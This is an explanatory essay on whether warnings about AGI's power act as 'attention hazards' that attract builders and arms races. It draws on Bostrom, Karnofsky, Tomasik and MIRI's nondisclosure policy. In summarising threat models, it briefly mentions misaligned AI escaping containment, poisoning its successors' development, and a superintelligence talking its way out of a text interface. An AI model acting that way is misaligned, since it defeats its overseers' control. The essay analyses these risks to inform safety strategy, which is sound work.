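# Attention hazards and the danger of advertising AGI's power

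## What an attention hazard is, and how a warning about AGI could be one

An attention hazard is the risk that someone creates by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) as one of several ways true information can do harm. It matters in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people who think AGI could end in catastrophe have hesitated to say so in public, because explaining the danger requires explaining how powerful AGI would be, and a listener may remember only the power and decide to build it.

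### The vocabulary of the warnings

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be to qualify. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was guided by over 100 experts, defines it as AI that matches human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. The choice of definition makes little difference to the argument about attention hazards, because a builder wants the advantage the system would bring, whatever it is called.

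*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence, the next step up from AGI, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If such systems came to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would call this a loss of control scenario.

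A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds that the lead required depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a dominant power might have to be safe from later attacks as well. The holder could be a state, a company or the AI system itself. Much of the trouble with AGI warnings comes from that ambiguity, since the person giving the warning has the AI system in mind, while the listener may imagine holding the advantage himself.

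### Information hazards and their six modes

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The 2009 draft of his typology, *Information Hazards*, and the 2011 journal version give the same definition and the same six modes of transfer. Bostrom catalogues the ways information can cause harm, but he leaves open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing. Calling a statement an information hazard therefore doesn't imply that anyone should withhold it.

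People often use the term "information hazard" loosely. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote a guide to the concept, points out two mistakes. Some people reserve the term for knowledge that hurts the person who learns it, such as a spoiler, but the worrying cases mostly hurt other people. Others apply it wherever harm is conceivable. The group thinks the term should require a specific reason to expect harm, even if none has happened yet, and prefers "potential information hazard" when harm is only conceivable.

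Bostrom's six modes are these:

- Data hazard: specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- Idea hazard: a general idea creates the risk without any detailed specification.
- Attention hazard: someone draws notice to potent ideas or data, and the risk rises even though people already "know" them.
- Template hazard: a person or organisation serves as a bad model, which others may copy without noticing that they do.
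- Signaling hazard: a statement or an act reveals something about the sender, apart from its content.
- Evocation hazard: the manner of telling, such as a vivid description, stirs up states of mind that dry prose would leave dormant.

An idea can be hazardous even without details, because a well-prepared developer may need little else. Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A physicist with that idea and a laboratory can work out the rest. A demonstration is more hazardous still, because it removes the fear that the effort is hopeless and so makes it more likely that someone else will try and succeed.

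An idea hazard in this sense is most dangerous when the idea is new to the listener, but an attention hazard can involve an idea the listener has known for years and never acted on.

### Why naming the best option helps

Bostrom supports the category by arguing that someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and doesn't know which would work best. Finding out takes effort, so his ignorance protects his potential victims even when no single fact is secret. Defenders, meanwhile, study their own weak points and focus public discussion on the worst ones. An adversary who follows that discussion learns where experts expect the most damage. If a society's defence debate is all about viral attack, Bostrom writes, its enemies may infer that viruses are a more promising field than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. A more accurate ranking of vulnerabilities is therefore also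 more useful to an adversary.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a group can investigate only five weapons out of a hundred, and that only one would suit its purpose. If it chooses at random, it has a 5% chance of finding that weapon. A defender then publishes a list of the ten that worry him most, and the suitable one is on it. If the group picks its five from the list, its chance rises to 50%. The list raises the group's chance without explaining how to make any of the weapons, even if descriptions of all hundred were already public.

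This is why earlier publication does not remove the risk: the library held the idea but did not provide the ranking, which was the valuable part. Bostrom adds that each further discussion makes an idea more salient, and he suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much potential it still has. Out of a similar worry, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits the citations from one paragraph, on the ground that each new link to a public hazard adds a little to a tragedy of the commons.

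The danger of publicizing an idea depends partly on who hears it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that if the people to fear are few and highly sophisticated, they probably know the easy ideas already or will soon find them, so open discussion adds little risk. If they are many and unsophisticated, most of them may never find even an easily rediscovered idea on their own, and publicity gives it to them. The paper notes that the hazard also depends on the resources needed to act on the idea. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could make a nuclear weapon, whereas one individual could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

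AGI falls somewhere between these cases. Building it takes enormous resources. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US national income, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. So the listeners who matter are those who have that much money or could raise it. By the rule of Lewis and colleagues, this should be reassuring if those listeners have also thought hard about AI. The listener a warning could change is a rich government or investor that has never taken the idea seriously.

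The listener also doesn't have to wish anyone ill. Bostrom's search argument features an adversary, but an ambitious firm or state also has to search for technologies worth funding. His typology allows for this, since its "competitiveness hazard" category includes harm that comes from a rival learning something useful, even if the rival has no hostile intent.

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), which adapts the typology to machine learning, divides awareness into two parts. A would-be user has to realise that the technology could serve him, and then he often has to convince a superior who controls the budget. Authoritative third parties can supply the compelling argument he needs. The paper's example is a scammer who wants his boss to pay for voice cloning. An engineer who wants a minister or an investor to pay for AGI is in a similar position,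 and a letter from eminent scientists about its world-changing power would help him persuade them.

Suppression is also risky, because conspicuously going quiet about an idea can draw attention to it in a way that never mentioning it does not. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea suggest that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues find the same problem with late secrecy, because a public dispute over whether to release something advertises it.

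### Four claims in one warning

Bostrom's paper itself contains a brief warning about AGI. He writes that an AI whose general reasoning exceeds that of humans would bring an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. He adds that a superintelligence confined to a text interface might talk its way out. Chan and colleagues give a much fuller and more recent warning, about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems that do AI research compress years of progress into months or less. A typical AGI warning makes four claims, all of which appear in their paper.

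1. It is possible. AI systems, they write, are on track to automate most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it, and they see a coherent path from there to an intelligence explosion.
2. It would be decisive. A state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace.
3. It may come soon. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.
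4. Its own builders could lose control of it. Misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors or escape containment, with human extinction as the extreme outcome.

The second claim depends on a quantity *r*, which Chan and colleagues use for the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress makes the automated workforce larger and better, but each further advance becomes harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. Estimates from historical data range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's speed. Chan and colleagues stress how uncertain this is; for example, a shortage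 of computing power for experiments might stop the acceleration. But it does explain how a small lead could become a large one, which is also what would most interest an ambitious reader.

To see how the claims pull, consider a builder who weighs his prospects roughly like this:

value of trying = *p* × [(1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *D*] − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that he gets the system built, *V* what he gains if it works for him, *q* the chance that he loses control of it, *D* what he loses in that case, and *C* the cost of the attempt. The first claim raises *p*, and the second raises *V*, probably by a great deal. The third makes the gain seem nearer and delay riskier, since a rival may get there first (though it might discourage a builder already hopelessly behind). Only the fourth claim, which raises *q* and *D*, gives a builder with a real chance of winning a reason to hold back.

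A builder can have reason to go ahead despite a substantial risk of losing control. Leaving cost aside, if losing control would be exactly as bad for him as winning would be good, he should go ahead whenever he puts *q*, the probability of losing control, below one half. If losing control would be nine times as bad, he should still go ahead when *q* is below 10%. He estimates *q* for his own project, with his own engineers, and *D*, the harm from losing control, includes harm to others only if he cares about it.

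A warning that makes the fourth claim can leave out the date, but it can't really leave out the first two claims, because an AI system that nobody could build, or that had little power, would be no threat if it escaped. Even very short warnings include the claim about power. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, describes systems that could outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks and gives the coming decade as the companies' target. Warners can still choose which claim to emphasize. Hendrycks and colleagues open with the danger that AI could "rupture the balance of power", which presents the second claim as a national security concern.

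In Bostrom's terms the four claims fall under different modes:

- That AGI is possible is an idea hazard for anyone who has never considered it, and an attention hazard for everybody else, since the idea has long been in print.
- That it would be decisive is the purest attention hazard of the four. It singles out one technology among many as the one that matters most, and so does the listener's search for him.
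- That it may come soon is an attention hazard too, as it turns a remote possibility into something to budget for. It shades into a data hazard when it rests on figures that only insiders have.
- That builders could lose control is, on its own, a deterrent. The risk is that people half-absorb it.

Bostrom's category of ideological hazards, from a second list that sorts hazards by their effects, covers messages that people only half absorb. An ideological hazard arises when information combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge and leads someone in a bad direction. For example, a listener might accept that AGI would be decisive but wrongly assume that competent engineers could easily control it. Bostrom notes that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more.

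A warning's effect also depends on who gives it (signaling) and how it is written (evocation). The signatories of Chan and colleagues' paper include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so readers can infer, apart from anything the paper argues, that people inside the leading companies take the prospect seriously. A vivid story about a machine that takes over the world may excite some readers who would have been unmoved by a dry account.

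### A warning is not a recipe

None of the four claims includes instructions for building AGI. Publishing methods is a separate hazard, and it helps different people. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort hazards by how much skill the recipient needs. Product hazards, such as finished software, help people with almost no technical ability. Data hazards, such as trained models or code, help people with some technical ability but no top researchers. Attention hazards help people who had not realised that the technology could be useful to them. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) deals with the technical kind and argues that fixes for faulty models should spread widely, while details of potentially dangerous capabilities call for more care.

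A laboratory can guard its code perfectly and still create an attention hazard through its chief executive's speeches, while an obscure technical paper can reveal dangerous details but attract little attention. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that the remedies may conflict. Someone worried about attention would avoid telling journalists how criminals might use voice cloning, but public concern may be needed to make telephone companies build defences against it. A person who warns about AGI similarly hopes that concern will make governments and laboratories guard against its dangers.

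### If the warning is wrong

Bostrom restricts information hazards to true information, because everyone already knows that falsehoods can hurt. The restriction is awkward for AGI because nobody yet knows whether AGI would be decisive or whether it will come soon. A warning that falsely claims either would not be an information hazard under his definition, but it could attract builders just as well as a true one, because builders act on what they believe.

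The strict definition may also apply indirectly. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who is committed to obeying a scripture but doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. The command is bad, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning that truth would harm Bob. Similarly, it may be true that leading scientists expect AGI to confer decisive power, even if they are mistaken, and a government could start a programme because of that fact alone.

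Whether the warning is true does affect how bad the result would be. If AGI's power turns out to be exaggerated, the builders attracted by the warning will have wasted money and perhaps frightened their rivals. If the power is real and control is easy, the outcome depends on who wins. Attracting builders does the most harm if the warner was right on all four counts.

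## The case for keeping quiet

Some people who believed all four claims doubted whether they should repeat them. Around 2017, in an online forum thread about how to persuade AI researchers to take the risk seriously, one commenter played devil's advocate. The commenter pointed out that believing AI is risky means believing it is powerful, and that most people still underrated its power. Governments did not yet have large teams hiring away all the talent. Spreading news of the danger might unintentionally start an arms race. The commenter called this a "crucial consideration", meaning a point that could overturn a whole plan if correct.

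The commenter saw roughly three options:

- Tell no one, and work in secret.
- Tell the people who are close to building AGI.
- Tell everyone.

Telling everyone might be most efficient, and it might reach some builders whom a narrower campaign would miss. But it would also reach people with money who had never thought about AGI. In the end, the commenter wanted to work out how to tell only the builders.

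Another participant thought the worry was minor. A warning raises awareness of AI as well as of its risks, but so many people already cared about AI that a little more interest would hardly matter. The commenter replied that few of those people thought about *general* AI, and that the establishment was probably still jaded after the "AI winters", the periods when funders lost patience with the field. A third participant wondered whether AGI ought to remain a laughing stock among world leaders until researchers had learned to align it with their goals.

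Telling only the builders has its own difficulties. One participant, who claimed to be an AI researcher, had read the arguments, found them unconvincing, and wanted to see working code for an AI that somebody could have made by accident and that could do cataclysmic harm. Someone answered that nobody who had such code would show it, because keeping it from other people would matter far more than winning the argument. A demonstration is therefore the evidence most likely to persuade a builder, but by Bostrom's reasoning it is also what most encourages imitators.

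A warning might also change what existing builders work on. A later forum commenter raised this objection to a proposal to lobby employees of the leading AI companies. The proposal's supporters saw little risk in it because those employees were already doing the dangerous work. The commenter wrote that "AGI is dangerous" contains "AGI is powerful", which contains "power is possible". To argue that AGI would kill everyone by default, in the commenter's view, you have to argue that undiscovered algorithms could generalize across many domains and bring large jumps in capability, with no controllable relation to goals. A researcher who has spent years adjusting known algorithms to gain a few points on a benchmark may take that as a lead and start looking for new algorithms, or set out to build AGI directly.

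### How a listener ends up with half the message

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, describes the problem through a story about a friend in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). It goes like this:

1. You want your friend to care more about the risks of AI. You plan to argue that AI could be extremely powerful within your lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous.
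2. Your friend won't care about the danger unless he first accepts some version of the claim about power, so you start with power.
3. The claim about power is easier to understand. He accepts it, but he hasn't yet grasped the danger.
4. He decides that people or countries he likes must be the first to build powerful AI, and he runs off to help them do it as fast as possible.

Warnings about AGI can backfire even when everyone involved is honest and means no harm. The claim that AGI is dangerous depends on the claim that it is powerful, so a listener who takes in only the first part of the argument learns that AGI is powerful and misses the warning.

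A little arithmetic shows why greater eloquence may not help. Suppose that a share *a* of an audience accepts the claim about power, and that a share *b* of those people go on to understand the danger. Then *a* × (1 − *b*) of the audience learns only about the power, and *a* × *b* gets the whole message. If *a* is 60% and *b* is one third, then out of 100 listeners 40 learn only about the power, 20 learn both and 40 are unmoved. Now suppose a more gripping account of AI's power raises *a* to 90%. The numbers become 60 and 30. There are more cautious listeners than before, but there are still two incautious ones for each of them, because the ratio depends only on *b*. To improve it, the warner has to get better at explaining the harder half. (These figures are invented, and most people who learn only about the power will never build anything.)

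In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky had already named the two attitudes the friend chooses between. In the *caution frame*, the main danger is a rushed race that may end badly for everyone, through either misaligned AI or a struggle between rival powers. In the *competition frame*, what matters most is who builds powerful AI first. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone in the caution frame might discourage governments and investors from funding AI research and try to build trust between the major powers. Someone in the competition frame might want their own country to spend more and move faster. If a warning puts its listeners in the competition frame, it increases support for the race the speaker hoped to prevent.

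He expects people to favour competition by default, for reasons he doesn't think are great:

- Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than helping everybody avoid a bad outcome that nobody wanted.
- People are overconfident about who the good guys are.
- Speeding up a favoured country or company is lucrative and easy to feel energetic about, whereas restraint offers little of either.
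- Falling behind a frightening rival is a vivid fear. Misaligned AI is abstract, and it sounds like *The Terminator*.

Karnofsky puts serious weight on both frames and was unsure which was more useful. He also notes that the dichotomy is a simplification. Someone who cares mainly about caution may still want one country to hurry, so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later.

In the 2023 essay, Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like the story of the friend happen in "multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give specific examples. He is well placed to see such cases, since a major funder of AI safety work meets many of the people concerned. But readers can't check his account, and they can't tell how many instances there were or whether the people in them would have gone into AI anyway. Karnofsky mentions that someone could argue that warnings have done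 more harm than good overall, but says that he disagrees. He recommends speaking, provided that the speaker conveys the whole argument.

He distrusts certain messages in isolation. One is that powerful AI is important and may come soon. Another is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how. He distrusts this one because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". A vague warning can also do harm later. People who poorly understand the danger may see some early problem go away, decide the risk was smaller than they had thought, and press ahead at full speed.

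### Officials and the arms-race argument

Karnofsky worries especially about people in and around governments, particularly those in national security. He sees government culture as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and comparatively uninterested in threats to the whole world, such as pandemics. An official with those priorities may hear that AI is dangerous and conclude that his country has to build it first.

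The philosopher David Chalmers heard similar reasoning when he spoke about the intelligence explosion to cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They discussed whether the government might try to prevent it because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about preventing suffering, quotes Chalmers's account in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

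This was one conversation, and the people in it had no AI programme to start. But it is in one way more troubling than Karnofsky's story, because the friend in the story misses the danger, while the group at West Point had just been discussing it and still expected the country to go ahead.

Shulman and Armstrong explained in 2011 why a state might think the advantage from AI was worth the risk. (Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.) They expected the advantage to come mainly from an intelligence explosion, which could turn a lead of a few months into one of many technological generations. Better drones or other automated weapons would matter less, since a country slightly behind in those could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. The first five nuclear powers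 first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years have happened before. With AI, a gap like that might allow the leader to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals.

They also saw why the danger might not deter anyone. An accident would threaten all of humanity, but the benefits would go to the winner, so each competitor has a reason to give up some safety for speed. The countries most optimistic or cavalier about the risk would be more likely to take the lead.

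Tomasik accepted most of this reasoning but was wary of publicizing it. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first, and that powerful militaries would not let private research continue indefinitely once they noticed it. A friend pointed out that if the idea of an AI arms race became too widely known, governments might take it seriously and start the race sooner, leaving less time for safety work. So Tomasik wrote that "we may not want to popularize the arms-race consideration too openly". His caution was about advertising this particular argument, from which a state could learn what it stood to win, rather than about discussing the danger of AI in general.

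Before posting, Tomasik held two private conversations about whether he should, and the general view was that sharing the idea on LessWrong would do more good than harm. One reader still asked whether he had publicly posted an idea when it was an open question whether it should be discussed publicly. Another answered that a forum post was very different from campaigning in government circles. Tomasik added that telling governments might not be harmful on balance, because they might restrain a free-for-all among private developers, but he wanted a careful consensus before anyone tried it.

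One reader thought that governments might overlook AGI until it was too late for them to build it first, and that people worried about the risk should probably encourage them to overlook it. Another complained that one can't warn of AI's dangers without bragging of its power, and couldn't tell whether a warning would make a catastrophe more or less likely. That reader decided to warn anyone who already showed an interest in AI, which is close to the option of telling only the builders.

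### Why a few converts might outweigh many

A successful warning may make thousands of people more cautious and only a handful more ambitious, so anyone arguing for silence has to explain why that handful could matter more.

Publicizing AGI's power was risky partly because some of the people it alarmed were rich. In the 2010s, researchers had hardly any policies to recommend, so a worried member of the public could do little about AGI, but a rich person could pay for a laboratory. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) describes people who heard the warnings, had a lot of money but no relevant technical expertise, and did the one thing they could, which was to spend money on the problem.

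Another LessWrong post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* (2012), tried to quantify this fear. The AI company Vicarious had just raised $15 million. The poster imagined that this would set off a wave of similar projects worth $450 million over ten years, with a third of the money going to basic research on AGI capabilities. That would pay for about 1,500 researcher-years of work, with no strong incentive to make the results safe. The scenario seemed to depend on venture capitalists realising how much impact an AGI project could have, and the poster asked whether anyone could reverse the trend in public perception.

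One commenter replied that AI-related fields already had perhaps 10,000 researchers, who did at least 10,000 years of work every year, and that the fields had accumulated perhaps 150,000 years of work in total. The new projects would add about 1% to that total. To matter as much as all the earlier work, a year at a private AGI project would have to be about 100 times as consequential as an ordinary year of AI research, which the commenter found implausible. Another reader objected that research aimed at AGI was far more likely than narrow work to lead to a dangerous system. The argument that a few converts matter therefore depends on how much more consequential AGI research is, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that.

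A warning about AGI's power can also persuade a few very influential people to be cautious, such as a minister who decides to slow development, so influence alone doesn't settle whether to keep quiet. The better argument for silence is that builders need less cooperation than people who want restraint. One determined builder can start a race alone, but restraint works only if nearly everyone who could build AGI joins in, so a single cautious laboratory may do little more than keep itself out of the race. This difference is smaller if the person or group persuaded to be cautious can bind others, as a government can, and larger if the builders are spread across several countries.

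### Attention is hard to take back

Someone who warns the public about AGI's power can't make investors forget about AGI afterwards, and a public retraction would only draw more attention to it. This gives anyone who is unsure whether a warning will help a reason to wait, since they can still speak later. The reason is weaker if other people are about to publish the same warning, or if time to take precautions is running out.

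Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, add another argument for restraint. They consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take some step on behalf of all. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do good. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefit. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, when many other people could have done the same and hadn't.

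In their model, the probability that at least one person wrongly goes ahead with a harmful step is

*P* = 1 − [*F*(−*W*)]ᴺ

Here *W* is the true value of the step, which is negative because the step does harm, *N* is the number of people who could take it, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that one person's error is no larger than *x*. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and that *W* is −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. Even if nobody is reckless or selfish, a single person then goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty.

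Warnings about AGI fit the model fairly well, because anyone who believes them can publish and nobody can withdraw a warning on someone else's behalf. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a rational person in this position should imagine the case in which his choice makes the difference, where everyone else has looked at the question and decided against acting. That is evidence that he is too optimistic, so he should demand a larger expected benefit before he goes ahead. They calculate that, in a simple case where the errors are as widely spread as the true values, each of two people should act only if his estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

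Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend letting the most cautious member of the group decide, because whoever most underestimates a good initiative could then block it. They treat this kind of "spoiling" as part of the curse, and their example is the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Under their *principle of conformity*, people should become less likely to act alone, or to block alone, by enough to correct the bias. The group might do this by discussing the question and seeking agreement, as Tomasik did on a small scale.

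The argument also has limits when applied to public warnings. It doesn't show that warning is harmful, and if a warning is in fact beneficial, the curse does no damage, because somebody will probably give it. The formula assumes that people make independent errors. But people who read the same forums and go to the same conferences are likely to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them may count for only a few independent judges. And another person's silence is evidence of a hazard only if they kept silent because they thought speaking would do harm, not because they were busy or thought nobody would listen.

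### How quiet people really were

Nobody kept the basic idea secret. Shulman and Armstrong's paper cites I. J. Good's 1965 speculations about an ultraintelligent machine, Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity, 2004 books by Richard Posner and Martin Rees, and a paper that Stephen Omohundro presented at the 2007 Singularity Summit. They wrote in their abstract, which went up on a public blog, that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage.

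The Singularity Institute argued its case openly, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a rebuttal of what he called its "Scary Idea". In the forum discussion of his piece, one participant asked another to write up their fears as an essay, ideally for the institute to use as literature. In the 2012 thread about Vicarious, a commenter recommended spreading awareness of the risk and said the institute was already doing so.

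In October 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, discussed its plans with Karnofsky and two other critics. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the institute was running small pilot projects to see what worked for outreach and starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book came out in 2014 and presented the strategic picture to the public. The blogger Scott Alexander then published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a list of prestigious researchers who had raised the issue in public. When he later wanted to write a persuasive essay, he found that many already existed, so he tested several on his readers in *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016).

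What many people in the field did avoid was campaigning among the general public and among policymakers. In August 2017 Zach Freitas-Groff asked on his blog whether efforts to make AI safe should include public outreach. He describes the predominant view in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017): only research was useful for the time being, and even outreach to elites should wait. This is good evidence that people held back, but the reasons he heard had nothing to do with attracting builders:

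- Nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was little to ask politicians for.
- Regulation might tie the hands of ethical developers and leave the field to bad ones.
- The problem lay almost entirely in the future, so working on it was like working on climate change in 1900.
- It was unclear how harmful autonomous weapons would be, so even that nearer issue offered no obvious campaign.

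An earlier discussion about persuading the general public also raised worries about credibility and effectiveness. In *MIRI strategy*, a thread from about 2013, one participant asked why MIRI had no simple pamphlet or video to persuade people that AI could be a serious danger. The participant had been convinced after only about 20 minutes of conversation, and so thought a pamphlet or video might reach a million people. Some replied that the ideas were too far from what most people already believed for a pamphlet to work. Others feared that overexposure would make the subject disreputable, as they thought had happened to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, or that support from groups such as Greenpeace would make people associate it with hostility to technology. In early 2013, MIRI's leadership also doubted that outreach would work on even a tenth of the most intelligent AI researchers until the arguments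 were clearer.

The attention hazard is a documented motive for a few people, who had particular audiences in mind. Tomasik states it outright and applies it to governments. The forum commenters raise it as a worry, though most of them don't say whether they acted on it. Karnofsky gives it in 2023 as a reason for care about which messages to spread. Anyone who claims that the field as a whole avoided politicians because it feared an arms race is inferring a motive that is absent from most of the surviving explanations.

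The documented reasons are enough to explain why people held back. Some may also have feared drawing attention to the idea, which would have given them a reason not to publish that fear. Someone may have told Freitas-Groff that there was nothing to ask politicians for while privately worrying about what politicians would do with the idea. But when a worry like that goes unrecorded, it is easy to attribute it to people who never had it.

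### Withheld research is a different matter

In the best-known act of secrecy in AI safety, MIRI announced in November 2018 that most of its research results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", staying inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. It had been deciding case by case whether to publish results since at least early 2013. MIRI gives its reasons in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), and the main hazard it discusses is technical. Its researchers hoped to replace confused ideas about how intelligent systems pursue goals with clear ones, and they could not predict what else those ideas might be used for.

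MIRI illustrates the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts upper and lower bounds on the errors in a calculation, which makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. A safety discovery like this would be fine to publish widely. Probability theory helped researchers discover modern machine learning, and a safety discovery like it might help people build more powerful systems, perhaps many years later. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so it preferred to delay publication.

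The same worry was slowing the institute's own researchers. Many of them shied away from ideas whose consequences for AI capabilities they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported that they could think more freely in closed meetings. Apart from the hazards, the institute also didn't want to spend time explaining half-finished ideas to people who had no use for them. It expected the policy to lose it recruits, feedback and donations.

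A person could favour this policy and still want to warn the world about AGI, because they could do so without revealing unpublished mathematics. MIRI called well-targeted outreach highly valuable, but said it was leaving this work to others partly because so many were already doing it. Its impression in 2018 was that outreach and field-building made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI, and if that was even roughly right, the field was not keeping quiet at the time.

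Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) covered the policy within a week and quoted Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Both organisations planned to say less about how their systems or theories worked, but neither promised to say less about how powerful AI might become. MIRI later turned towards policy and outreach, and a reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) welcomed the change as something they had hoped for from the institute for a while.

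## The case for speaking despite the hazard

Karnofsky, who told the story of the friend rushing off to build AI, also published a long series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he thinks good communicators can do better than discussing the subject only with people they know well, though he admits the risk of backfire makes that tempting. He also doubts that silence would have made the world safer.

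### If nobody had warned anyone

Karnofsky imagines that if nobody had tried to raise awareness, almost nobody would know about the major risks from AI and there would be almost no community working on them. He grants that such a world might have more time before anyone builds dangerous AI, but he still thinks it would be worse on balance.

Whether warnings are worth the hazard depends on how much sooner they bring dangerous AI and how many more people they lead to work on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that without warnings dangerous AI is thirty years away and five people work on safety throughout. With warnings, it is twenty years away and 300 people work on safety. That makes 150 person-years of safety work without warnings and 6,000 with them. The figure of 300 is realistic, at least for the early 2020s. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an overview of the problem, puts the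 number of people working directly on it at around 300, and 2020 spending on reducing the worst risks at around $50 million.

The five is a guess, and probably too low for the later years. AI systems that misbehaved in public would have alarmed some people even if no philosopher had written about them. These people would add to the numbers in both worlds, so the head start would matter less. The extra ten years would also have benefits beyond research. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues in favour of delay that geopolitics changes often, so each additional year brings a fresh chance that hostile countries will become easier to deal with.

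Karnofsky also compares the real world with total silence, which few people wanted. Someone who favored telling only the builders could reply that private conversations might have produced a research community too. But it would have been hard to know whom to talk to, because nobody could have listed in advance the people who would be persuaded. Grace says that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky (a co-founder of MIRI) and other early thinkers convinced a number of people to worry, herself included.

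We also don't know how much time silence could gain. In July 2025, in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky considered a related case in which everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because plenty of other people wanted to win and would take over the investment and much of the talent. By then he was working at Anthropic, an AI company his wife had co-founded, so he had an interest in the conclusion. His estimate is also for 2025, so it doesn't show how much later the race would have begun if nobody had written about AGI in 2005 or 2014, when there were far fewer competitors to fill a gap.

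### Whether information can hold builders back

People can't choose to avoid a danger they have never heard of. Grace goes further and suggests that hearing of it might sometimes be enough. Her example is that the whole world coordinates to eat hardly any sand. It manages this without a treaty, because eating sand is in almost nobody's interest and almost everybody knows it. The argument for AI runs as follows:

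1. Building a certain kind of AI would leave the builder worse off, even if he had no rivals.
2. Builders come to understand this.
3. Each of them then holds back for his own sake, without having to trust anyone else.

Grace writes that if AI is that dangerous, restraint could come largely from something as simple as the "distribution of good information". She adds that somebody would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

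Grace's argument doesn't depend entirely on everyone understanding the risk. People rarely wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more beautiful, because it would now seem weird. Concern about AI research might similarly deter people who don't share it from doing the research, or lead many countries to pass similar laws without negotiating. Countries have already converged in this way against the genetic manipulation of humans. Grace thinks it could make a country more competitive, yet to her knowledge few pursue it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

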